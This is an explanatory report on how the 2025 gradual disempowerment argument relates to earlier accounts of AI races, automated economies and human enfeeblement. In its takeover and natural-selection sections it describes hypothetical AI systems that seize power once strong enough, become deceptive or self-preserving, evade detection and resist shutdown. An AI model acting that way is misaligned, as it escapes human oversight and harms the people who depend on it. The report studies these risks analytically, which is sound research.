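# What the 2025 gradual disempowerment argument added to earlier accounts of AI races and human enfeeblement

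## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own economy, culture and governments through many small steps, without any artificial intelligence (AI) ever seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot run without people's work, thought and cooperation. AI may come to do most of that work and thinking. The institutions would then lose their main reason to serve people, and decline in one would speed up decline in the others.

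Parts of the gradual disempowerment argument were already familiar by 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, several overviews of AI risk had described companies and states racing to hand work over to machines, an economy run mostly by AI, and people forgetting how to manage their own affairs, which these texts call enfeeblement. These ideas mostly appeared in longer lists of risks that also included engineered pandemics and rogue AI. This report asks whether the 2025 paper made a claim that the earlier texts lack or only gave their ideas a new name. The answer depends on who had written what, and when, and on a few ideas that the texts use without much explanation.

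### The texts, by date

- **2022.** Hendrycks and Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), named enfeeblement as one of eight speculative hazards ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).
- **June 2023.** Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI", imagined automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people.
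- **June 2023.** Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, traced a path from competition through an automated economy to dependence on machines.
- **January 2024.** Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, a paper revised a year later, argued that many smaller harms could add up to a collapse.
- **August 2024.** Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, in *The AI Risk Repository* (2026 edition), gathered the existing lists of AI risks into one database, which they have enlarged since.
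- **January 2025.** Kulveit and colleagues published the full gradual disempowerment paper. A shorter version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), *Position*, followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Some of these people had worked together. Hendrycks and Mazeika contributed to two of the texts, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, had written with Critch in 2020 about the existential risks that AI research might create.

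### Lists of risks

A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into classes, usually so that an engineer or a regulator can check for gaps. Critch and Russell base theirs on fault tree analysis, a safety engineering technique. They start with the harm to avoid, ask a yes-or-no question about it, and branch on the answer until every possible case is classified. Their five questions concern accountability: whether a unified group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they foresaw substantial risk, whether they meant harm, and whether they were acting for a state. The answers yield six types of risk. A scenario in which thousands of firms automate and nobody in particular is to blame is classified at the first question, as "diffusion of responsibility".

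Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy of AI risks can easily be complete without being useful. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, for example, would cover every case but teach nothing. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to address them. Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause: people who intend harm, competitive environments that push people to cause harm, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control.

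Any scheme that sorts risks into categories has trouble with causes that cross its boundaries. The 2026 edition of the repository holds 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks, which Slattery and colleagues sort by domain into 24 subdomains. They put "competitive dynamics" under socioeconomic and environmental harm, enfeeblement in "loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction, and AI that pursues its own goals under system safety. They concede that their database could not capture how risks interact, or how likely or severe they are, so a chain of events running from a race to lost skills to a weakened electorate would appear as unrelated rows. But Hendrycks and colleagues, who also wrote a list of risks, describe the path from competition to dependence as one continuous story. If the 2025 argument is new, then, it must add more than the observation that risks are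 linked.

### Misaligned AI, and two ways to lose control

An AI system is misaligned when what it pursues conflicts with what people want, especially its designers or users. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a mundane example: systems that optimise for watch time and clicks, which are easy to measure. These systems have led some users into conspiracy theories, although nobody wanted that result. The same kind of error in a far more capable system could be catastrophic.

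Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, whether that system is a piece of software, an economy, a culture or a state. They say they are not claiming that existing institutions are just or that they satisfy people in every instance. With this definition, one can ask whether an economy is misaligned even if every program in it does exactly what its owner asked. That question wouldn't make clear sense if only machines could be misaligned.

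Most writing on AI catastrophe has been about a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which abrupt, large-scale events end humanity or ruin its prospects beyond recovery. The usual example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more if nobody switches it off and if it controls more factories, energy and computers. Every gain makes the next one easier, until people are in the way or are themselves raw material, even though the system does not hate them. In other versions, the system behaves well while it is weak and tries to take over only when it can win.

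People could also lose control slowly, without any AI setting out to seize it. A company lets AI choose its suppliers, a ministry lets it draft regulations, and a newspaper lets it write the news. Each decision is sensible on its own, and someone could probably reverse it. But after enough of them, the people nominally in charge may be unable to understand or change what is happening. In 2023, two years before the gradual disempowerment argument, Hendrycks and colleagues had already distinguished a "violent coup" by AIs from a "gradual slide into dependence".

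Both routes can end in an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, however quickly it happens. In Kasirzadeh's account, damage builds up gradually until a triggering event causes a sudden collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that the catastrophe can happen without a final crash. The routes also differ in what would prevent them. A paperclip maximiser would have done no harm if its goals had matched those of its makers. On the slow route, according to Kulveit and colleagues, society as a whole can drift away from human interests even while each AI system faithfully follows its local instructions. If they are right, the usual technical remedy of making each system obey its designers is not enough.

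### The labour share

The labour share of income, which recurs in this debate, is the part of everything an economy earns that goes to people for their work, such as wages and salaries. The rest goes mostly to owners of land, machines, buildings and companies. Kulveit and colleagues report that the American labour share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, through electrification, the car and the computer. They take this as a sign that the economy still runs mainly on human effort. They also take consumer spending, about 70 per cent of American output, as a sign that the economy still produces mainly for human wants.

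A falling labour share need not mean poorer workers. Suppose the country grows until it earns 1,000 while the share drops to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100 instead of 60, and they can buy more than before, but the other 900 answers to somebody or something else. If the share fell to 3 per cent, they would receive 30 and be worse off in the midst of a tenfold boom. (Some of them would own shares or receive state benefits, and the labour share counts neither.)

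### The race as a collective action problem

Competition is the usual explanation for why people would hand over control they would rather keep. It can create a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself but the result is one that none of them wanted. Pollution is the standard example, and Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI.

In a simple example, two firms compete for the same customers, and each must decide whether people will keep reviewing the decisions of its AI systems. The numbers here are invented, and only their order matters. The customers are worth 10 in total, and firms that make the same choice split them evenly. Review costs a firm 1 and slows it down, so a firm that drops review while its rival keeps it wins 8 of the 10. Each firm that drops review also causes damage, through uncaught errors and the gradual loss of know-how,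 that costs each of the two firms 2.

| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 6 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | A gets 6, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both firms keep oversight, each gets 5 from customers less 1 for review, or 4. If only A drops it, A gets 8 less 2 for damage, or 6, while B gets 2 less 1 for review and 2 for damage, or −1. If both drop it, each gets 5 less 4 for the damage from both firms, or 1. A does better by dropping oversight whether B keeps it (6 against 4) or drops it (1 against −1), and the same holds for B. So both drop it and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The managers need not be reckless or ill-informed, since they would still have reason to drop oversight with the table in front of them.

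In this example, dropping oversight always raises a firm's payoff by 2 and lowers its rival's by 5. A regulator could therefore end the problem with a fine of 3, and both firms should welcome it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend regulation and international coordination for this reason. But the fine must exceed the gain from dropping oversight, which might grow from 2 to 20 as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

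The dilemma also depends on how much of the damage falls on the firm that causes it. Dropping oversight brings a firm 3 in extra customers and 1 in saved costs. If the damage to itself were 5 instead of 2, it would keep oversight whatever its rival did. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which even an enormous risk does not deter. Military leaders might believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AIs, perhaps resulting in extinction, and that holding back means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If they regard defeat as about as bad as extinction, they will accept the 10 per cent risk. They would hold back only if they thought extinction roughly ten times worse than defeat, on a simple expected-loss calculation that ignores the chance of losing the war anyway.

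Some people doubt that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, considers two rivals who could each build a superintelligent AI. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, but if the winner loses control of its AI, both get −9. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone with a 10 per cent chance of losing control has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Below 10 per cent, each side does better by building, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 per cent, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would still build if it expected the other to. This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one good and one bad. To reach the good one, the players need assurance about each other more than punishment.

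The correction seems sound for a race towards one decisive machine. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible result despite its title. It models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. They tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. Otherwise, cooperation becomes more stable, though not certain. The correction has much less force for gradual handover, because no single firm causes a catastrophe when it stops reviewing its software. The damage is small, arrives late and spreads over everyone. In a market of a thousand firms instead of two, each would bear about a thousandth of the damage it did, and the temptation to drop oversight would be almost irresistible even if the total damage were ruinous.

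Nearly all the texts on the list rely on this competitive logic. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that organisations may cede control to AI "in order to keep up". In Critch and Russell's story, companies that keep human workers fall behind their fully automated competitors, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare firms that refuse AI to a clothing company with manual looms. Slattery and colleagues give competition its own subdomain. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put a company at a "significant competitive disadvantage", and they say much the same of states. Kasirzadeh relies on competition least. She likens the build-up of AI harms to greenhouse gases and nuclear arsenals, but her argument is about how damage spreads from one part of society to another, which can happen without rivals pressuring each other. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch and Russell's description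 of control passing to machines under competitive pressure and say that this risk "matches ours", so the race cannot be what was new in 2025.

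## The 2023 view: races lead people to hand over work and then lose the ability to take it back

Competition can explain why a firm hands work to machines, but not why the firm, or the society around it, could not take the work back after seeing the results. Of the texts published before 2025, the 2023 overview answers this most fully. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people who hand over enough work eventually lose the skills and understanding they would need to reverse the decision.

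### From competition to lost control

The argument begins with companies rushing to release products. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks, users were reporting threats from the chatbot. Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

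Hendrycks and colleagues cite three industrial disasters as precedents. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus without adequately testing its new stabilising software or training pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary cut maintenance and training as profits fell, and in 1984 its pesticide plant leaked gas that killed thousands.

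The three cases are good evidence that firms under pressure skimp on safety, which few people would dispute. They are weaker evidence that competition leads to a permanent loss of control, because that requires a firm to give up the work itself as well as the safety margin. Ford still knew how to build a safe car, and a jury could understand the Pinto well enough to hold the company liable. At Boeing and Bhopal, the corners were cut by people, whom others could investigate.

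According to the overview, this happens because AI becomes cheaper and better than employees at more and more tasks. Economists have long predicted something similar. In 1952, Wassily Leontief said that labour would become "less and less important". So far, machines have mostly made workers more productive instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI could be different because it would be an agent and not merely a tool. A human-level AI could by definition do anything a person can do, while also working around the clock, running as many copies and processing information much faster. A weaver who lost a job to the power loom could look for work that looms could not do, but human-level AI could do that other work too. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mass unemployment would follow and leave individuals dependent on whoever owns the AI systems.

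AI research is one of the jobs that AI could take over. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggest that they could make decades of progress in a few months. Speed alone gives roughly that figure, since three months at 100 times human speed is 25 years of thought. Experiments would not run 100 times faster, so the real gain would be smaller. Even a much smaller gain could leave regulators trying to understand systems that newer ones had already replaced.

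Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to end up completely reliant on AI even if society provides for everyone who loses a job. As problems grow more complex and arrive faster, people hand over more functions because it is convenient. AI causes some of the new complexity, and the only workable response may be to use more AI. Eventually machines do nearly all the intellectual work and then nearly all the physical work. People then have little reason to learn difficult things, and after a while nobody knows how the systems that keep everyone alive work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines tend to every need of idle humans aboard a spaceship. At the end of this "gradual slide into dependence", which they contrast with a violent coup, humanity "is no longer in effective control".

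Handing over work can become irreversible gradually, with no single year as the point of no return. A company that automates its accounts department this year could rehire the accountants next year if it regretted the decision. Twenty years later, there might be no accountants to rehire, no teachers to train new ones, and accounts that were never meant for humans to read.

In this account, firms hand over work because their rivals do, and individuals hand it over because it saves effort. A rule that binds every firm can remove the first motive, since no firm then loses business by keeping its staff. It doesn't affect the second, because people who let a machine do their thinking usually aren't competing with anyone. Most of the overview's proposals (safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI) address rivalry. The closest it comes to addressing convenience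 is its proposal to keep people in the loop on important decisions so that they can double-check them. But that works only while there are people competent to do the checking, and on this account their number falls every year.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard a failure to stop AI races as the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, even though their overview has a chapter on rogue AIs.

### The story of the autonomous economy

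The overview's chapter on races includes a short story, "Autonomous Economy", that puts these steps in order and adds others. It begins with people letting AI draft their emails. The AI does this faster and better than they could, so they give it more tasks and check its work less. Some companies then gain an advantage by automating whole departments, and their competitors do the same to avoid falling behind. Companies make more copies of the systems that perform best, and so unwittingly spread traits such as deception and self-preservation when these help a system succeed. Charming systems that befriend their users also spread widely and become hard to remove.

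As AI systems make more of the decisions, they deal more with one another, and they evaluate information much faster than people can. Business becomes too fast for humans to follow, so it makes sense to hand over still more decisions, which speeds business up again. The loop ends in a fully autonomous economy that people no longer govern.

This could happen without anyone deciding to abolish human review. Suppose, for example, that a manager can properly examine 50 decisions a day, and the company makes 50 a day. If faster systems double the company's decisions every year, it will make 1,600 a day after five years, and the manager will be able to examine only 50 of them, or about 3 per cent. A competitor that insisted on reviewing all 1,600 would need 32 managers and would still be slower.

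The 2010 "flash crash" is a partial precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They use it to warn about automated warfare, but it also fits an economy that runs faster than its supervisors. The market recovered quickly, though, and people still understood how it was supposed to work, whereas the 2023 account assumes that they eventually lose that understanding.

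With AI taking care of almost everything, the people in the story stop acquiring skills and lose the ability to look after and govern themselves. They also turn to AI companions, which offer company without the give and take of human friendship. They see less of each other, and lose their social skills and their ability to cooperate. This loss is important to the argument because people would have to act together to take back control. Workers would have to organise, voters would have to agree on a policy, and governments would have to trust each other enough to carry it out. A population that still had its engineers could fail if it had forgotten how to cooperate. Some people in the story also come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, so switching them off is no longer politically possible.

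The story then goes further than the argument it illustrates. Competition keeps favouring selfish AIs, nobody is watching closely enough to notice, and the AIs eventually pursue their own goals with catastrophic results. In the argument about convenience and lost know-how, dependence is a disaster even if every AI behaves well. In the overview, enfeeblement is therefore one way for humanity to lose its future, and it also removes the defences people would need against AIs that turned harmful for some other reason. Someone who finds selfish AI far-fetched could reject the story's ending and still accept everything up to the companions.

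### Natural selection among AI systems

The claim that competition breeds selfish AI rests on a separate argument, taken largely from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which Hendrycks had published a few months earlier. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin observed that natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals differ, their characteristics pass to the next generation, and some variants spread faster than others. Algorithms that recommend videos or posts already meet these conditions. A platform refines the formats that keep people watching and drops the ones that don't, while platforms that refuse addictive formats lose their audience. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "survival of the most addictive".

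AI systems meet the conditions too. Many developers build systems with different features, base each new model on the last successful one, and imitate their rivals' successful models. How far a system spreads may depend on whether it can act without supervision, replace labour or avoid being switched off.

Even a small advantage is enough for one kind of AI system to become the majority if the process runs for long enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 out of 100 AI systems obey the law, while one breaks it whenever it is unlikely to be caught, and that companies copy the lawbreaker 20 per cent more often in each round because it earns slightly more. After 25 rounds, lawbreakers make up almost half of all systems, and after 50, about 99 per cent. No company needs to have wanted this, or even to have known which of its systems broke the law. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar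 contrast between an AI that follows the rule "never break the law" and one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", which has more options.

They doubt that even well-intentioned companies would resist the pressure by choosing safer systems. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 adopted a "capped-profit" structure to raise the money it needed to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which was meant to concentrate on safety but became convinced that it also had to sell products.

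The winning systems would also have little reason to treat people well. Cooperation evolved among humans partly because people could return the help they received. Once AI systems deal mostly with one another and think at least hundreds of times faster than people, humans would have little to offer in return, and consulting them would only cause delay. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI would have no more reason to cooperate with us than we have to cooperate with gorillas. They also ask readers to imagine a new species of human that doesn't die of old age, can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars, and becomes 30 per cent faster at thinking and acting each year. After ten years its members would be almost 14 times as fast as at the start, and after twenty years about 190 times, so it is hard to believe that the old species would remain in charge.

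One difficulty with the argument is that Hendrycks and colleagues call any trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI at people's expense, whatever the system intends or understands. This includes an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work, and one that runs a power grid so well that nobody dares to switch it off. The same standard would cover a combine harvester, because it replaced farm workers. Competition clearly favours selfishness in this broad sense, which means little more than that useful automation spreads. But evidence for this does not establish the much larger claim that competition favours deceiving and harming people.

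The result also depends on who does the selecting. Over thousands of years, farmers bred docile cattle by deciding which animals reproduced. In the example above, if customers, insurers and inspectors punished lawbreaking enough for companies to copy the lawbreaker 10 per cent less often, it would die out. The overview responds that a sufficiently clever AI could hide what it was doing. That seems right, but it narrows the conclusion, because selection would still remove the misconduct that people can detect. The danger then depends on how well people can inspect the systems they use. Enfeeblement would destroy that ability, so the two arguments are stronger together.

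### A single chain in 2023, separate hazards in 2022

It is tempting to summarise the older literature as a set of lists, with the race, the automated economy and enfeeblement as separate items that nobody connected before 2025. The summary fits *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* fairly well. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed eight speculative hazards side by side:

- weaponisation
- enfeeblement
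- eroded epistemics (people becoming less rational because of misinformation or manipulative AI)
- proxy misspecification (systems that exploit badly chosen goals)
- value lock-in
- emergent functionality (unexpected new abilities)
- deception
- power-seeking

They listed competition separately from enfeeblement, with an AI arms race among the risks to institutions and society, and competitive pressure among the risks to an organisation that operates AI. The entry on enfeeblement describes how know-how can erode as people delegate important functions to machines, until humanity can no longer govern itself.

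Even so, Hendrycks and Mazeika did not think of the eight hazards as independent. In the same paper, they warn researchers against searching for one root cause of an accident, because modern systems are full of feedback loops and causes that act together. They also mention the connection to competition when they remark that organisations cede control to keep up with competitors, but they do not build it into the structure of their list.

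The 2023 overview discusses enfeeblement in its chapter on the AI race, without giving it a separate heading. The discussion is in a passage on the corporate race called "Automated Economy". A caption there gives the sequence: machines automate more tasks, AI comes to run most of the economy, and people may end up enfeebled and dependent on AI for basic needs. This passage is about the economy, whereas the 2025 paper also covers culture and the state.

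### Persuasion and state power as the work of bad actors

The 2023 overview discusses how AI might change what people believe and how governments rule them, but it does so in its chapter on "Malicious Use", which also covers bioterrorism and the deliberate release of dangerous AI agents. That chapter is about people who set out to cause harm.

On this account, persuasive AI is dangerous because someone can use it to lie to millions of people individually. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots marketed as friends and lovers, and whoever controls such a chatbot could exploit its users' trust to spread propaganda. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that if a few companies or governments have the best systems, they can decide which stories everyone hears. They also worry that if everybody has them, falsehoods may become so common that people trust only a handful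 of authorities, or retreat into groups that believe nothing from outside. In either case, people lose a shared picture of reality, which makes them less able to cooperate, take part in civil society and solve collective problems, including those posed by AI.

One example in Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on malicious use involves no malice, though they give it only a sentence. They suppose that governments and companies build AI fact-checkers for good reasons and that these work exactly as intended. The public might still come to rely on them entirely to decide what is true, which would leave people less autonomous and exposed to any failure or hack. People would become dependent, as in the automated economy, but by giving up their judgement instead of their work.

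The account of state power begins with a government that tries to keep powerful AI from terrorists by increasing surveillance and restricting the technology to a trusted few. Those few can then use it to stay in power. AI could process so much information about the population that a shrinking group could control everyone else, with no need to "enlist millions of citizens to serve as willing government functionaries". Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but an AI does not die, so a regime that relied on one might last much longer. Companies could do something similar, using AI to influence the political system until they drown out citizens.

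Until now, a tyrant has needed many functionaries to watch people, keep files, make arrests and guard prisoners, and those functionaries could refuse. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues described how a tyrant would benefit if AI removed that check. They did not apply the idea to a well-meaning government that automates its offices to save money, though it would need just as few willing functionaries.

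How the overview classifies a risk affects the remedies it proposes. For malicious use, it recommends tighter biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models, tools that detect disinformation campaigns, and legal liability for developers. Restricting access makes terrorism harder but also concentrates power, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the need to balance these risks. Access restrictions and disinformation detectors would do little about a ministry that replaced its staff for ordinary reasons, or a public that had stopped checking facts for itself. Those cases call for something closer to the remedies in the chapter on races. The overview discusses connections between its categories only briefly, near the end.

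### Separate entries, rated one by one

The AI Risk Repository, a later database of risks maintained by Slattery and colleagues, divides the overview's single chain among several of its 24 subdomains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers trust and dependence that weaken people's autonomy and social ties. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers delegating key decisions, and includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers AI that destabilises systems that depend on human work and makes people value human skill less.

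Slattery and colleagues give "competitive dynamics" its own entry, defining it as a race in which developers or states build and deploy AI quickly, which makes them more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". In the overview, the race also pushes people to cede control to systems that may work perfectly well. The definition omits this second effect, which connects the race to enfeeblement.

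Experts have since rated the entries separately in a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and rated the severity of only those risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and again assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.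 Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

The results for the entries that correspond most closely to the overview's chain were as follows.

| Step in the 2023 argument | Repository entry | Experts claiming expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Competitive dynamics | 68 | Mean severity 3.49 out of 5; 16.6% chance of catastrophe, about 7% with precautions |
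| Replacement of workers | Inequality and decline in employment quality | 66 | 11% chance of catastrophe even with precautions |
| Reliance on AI | Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 8th among top concerns, 20th by severity |
| Lost know-how and control | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 127 | At least 5% chance of catastrophe with precautions |
| Human skill losing its value | Devaluation of human effort | 51 | At least 5% chance of catastrophe with precautions |

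The race tied for the highest mean severity of all 24 risks. The experts thought that modest precautions would more than halve its chance of causing a catastrophe, while the chance for unemployment and inequality would stay above 10 per cent. For concentration of power, it would fall only from 18 to 11 per cent. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks with higher starting scores have further to fall, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that the race is easier to fix than its consequences. The experts were also rating a race towards unsafe products, because that was the definition they were given.

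The low severity score for overreliance is not good evidence against the slide into dependence. The experts looked only five years ahead, and the scale's ten kinds of harm included deaths, damage to property, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not the loss of skills or of the ability to govern. Saeri and colleagues concede that people can picture a catastrophic outcome more easily for security threats than for gradual social change. When all the experts instead chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance rose from 20th place to 8th. The percentages may also be too high, because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

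The survey also could not measure how one risk leads to another. Saeri and colleagues chose the repository's categories partly because they were meant not to overlap. They acknowledge that some of the risks interact, but they did not ask how likely the risks were to occur together. Some of the experts' written comments do describe such links. One expert gave loss of agency a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 5 per cent with precautions, because "gradual disempowerment and value lock-in create systemic failure modes" that cheap controls seldom address. The 2025 paper was eight months old when the survey began, so this wording probably reflects its influence. Another expert thought that people could lose their agency because millions of AI agents would interact in ways nobody had planned, and society would depend on them too heavily to switch them off. The survey listed the interaction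 of AI agents and the loss of human agency as separate risks, in different domains.

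## Two earlier accounts of system-wide failure: self-sufficient industries and accumulating damage

Two texts from before 2025 treated the interaction of many systems as the danger itself, and the 2025 argument depends on both of their explanations. Critch and Russell explain why an economy might stop serving people, and Kasirzadeh explains how trouble in one part of society spreads to the rest.

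### Harm with nobody to answer for it

Critch and Russell's questions about accountability sort every society-wide harm from AI into one of six types:

1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single group created the technology or answers for it.
2. "Bigger than expected": for example, a company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters, and the collection leaks.
3. "Worse than expected": an email assistant earns more approval when it makes users nervous, and a large part of the population becomes distrustful.
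4. Willful indifference: some of a company's staff complain that it doesn't check whether its product benefits users, but the company is making too much money to change course, and an outside audit finds no fault because the software is too opaque to analyse.
5. Criminal weaponization.
6. State weaponization.

Every type except diffusion of responsibility depends on what an identifiable creator expected or intended. Critch and Russell point out a gap in Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, which presumed that the creators of a system shared one intention. When several systems with different purposes interact, there may be no shared intention.

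In their first example, scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about a person from public information, and employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they suspect and arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests reaches social media, the algorithm learns from it, and those people find it even harder to get a job. Courts try to ban the algorithm on privacy grounds but struggle, because the information is public.

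The loop runs through employers, police and public conversation, and none of them set it up. This is the closest Critch and Russell come to showing how problems in one institution add to problems in another. But the loop harms only one group, while everyone else in the society keeps their position. When Critch and Russell claim that it is possible "for all of humanity to become similarly disempowered", they give a purely economic explanation.

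### The production web

Critch and Russell ask whether industries could one day run without people, as algal blooms already do. The blooms take energy from the sun and materials from the sea, and sometimes release toxins that harm swimmers.

In their story, competing technology firms sell "management assistants" that analyse a company's finances and messages and recommend decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly, and one firm adds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Most people benefit, as products get cheaper and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Some of those who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Nearly every company either automates fully or closes.

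Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight then begin to trade with one another and with robotic factories that can make almost anything, and together they supply everything that any of them needs. Each company pursues a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors find no records that a person could easily read, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure of the answer, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies no longer have to appease anybody, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. At best, people manage a shutdown that brings decades of hardship and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies, or die out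 before they can organise a defence.

Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. The technology spread while it was useful to the people who used it.
2. Competition pushed institutions to hand control to AI, because automated companies worked faster and preferred to deal with others that were just as fast.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the web could supply itself, its companies had no incentive from production or consumption to protect people, and they eventually became harmful.

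The first three steps resemble the path from competition to dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues traced in the same month, in which people lose the ability to supervise the economy. The fourth step adds that companies lose their business reason to look after people. A bakery that poisoned its town would lose its bakers and its customers, so the owner has a motive to keep the flour clean even without a conscience or an inspector. In a production web, the mine sells to the steelworks, the steelworks to the robot factory, and the robot factory to the mine, so if people living nearby fall ill, none of these companies loses a worker or a sale.

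The motive to avoid harming people could disappear well before industries became self-sufficient. In an invented example, a factory makes a profit of 60 million a year from human customers. Its fumes would cut that profit by a tenth, or 6 million, so it pays to install a filter that costs 3 million a year. Now suppose the profit from human customers shrinks to 20 million because other machines buy most of the output. The fumes would then cost the factory only 2 million, so the filter would no longer be worth it, even though the factory still sells to people every day.

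Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to oil. People built the fossil fuel industry, but it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many places. The same was true of tobacco for many years, and Critch and Russell think an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly but much faster. The comparison is good evidence that an industry can resist the public. It also shows that the protection lost in the fourth step was never very strong, since both industries did enormous harm even though oil companies employ people and sell to them, and cigarette makers need smokers.

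Their other comparison is with ants that feed on acacia trees. Some species eventually lose the ability to digest other food and end up "enslaved" to protecting the trees. People could likewise come to rely on AI so heavily that they couldn't give it up, even if it became harmful. But the acacia still benefits from the ants' protection. People would be in a weaker position, because they would depend on a production web that didn't need them.

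Critch and Russell mainly propose regulation to prevent this. Small amounts of lead in food do damage too slowly for any one person to notice, so the US Food and Drug Administration relies on testing and record-keeping. Critch and Russell want something similar for algorithms, with companies reporting their use of computing power much as they report their finances. They also want an institution to monitor the whole "algorithmic economy" and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. These proposals assume that governments remain independent of the industry they oversee. That holds in the production web story, where regulators are slow and baffled but still on the public's side, though the oil example puts it in doubt.

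### Trade leverage and enfeeblement in 2020

Critch told the production web story before the 2023 taxonomy, in a March 2021 forum post titled *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post collects stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. The "process" in these stories is competitive pressure to produce, which persists whichever companies are competing.

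The economic reasoning is older still. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a technology as "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to. A whole economy of machines could meet this definition. They name four social conditions that make a disaster more likely: unsafe development races, economic displacement, human enfeeblement, and poor public discussion of the risks.

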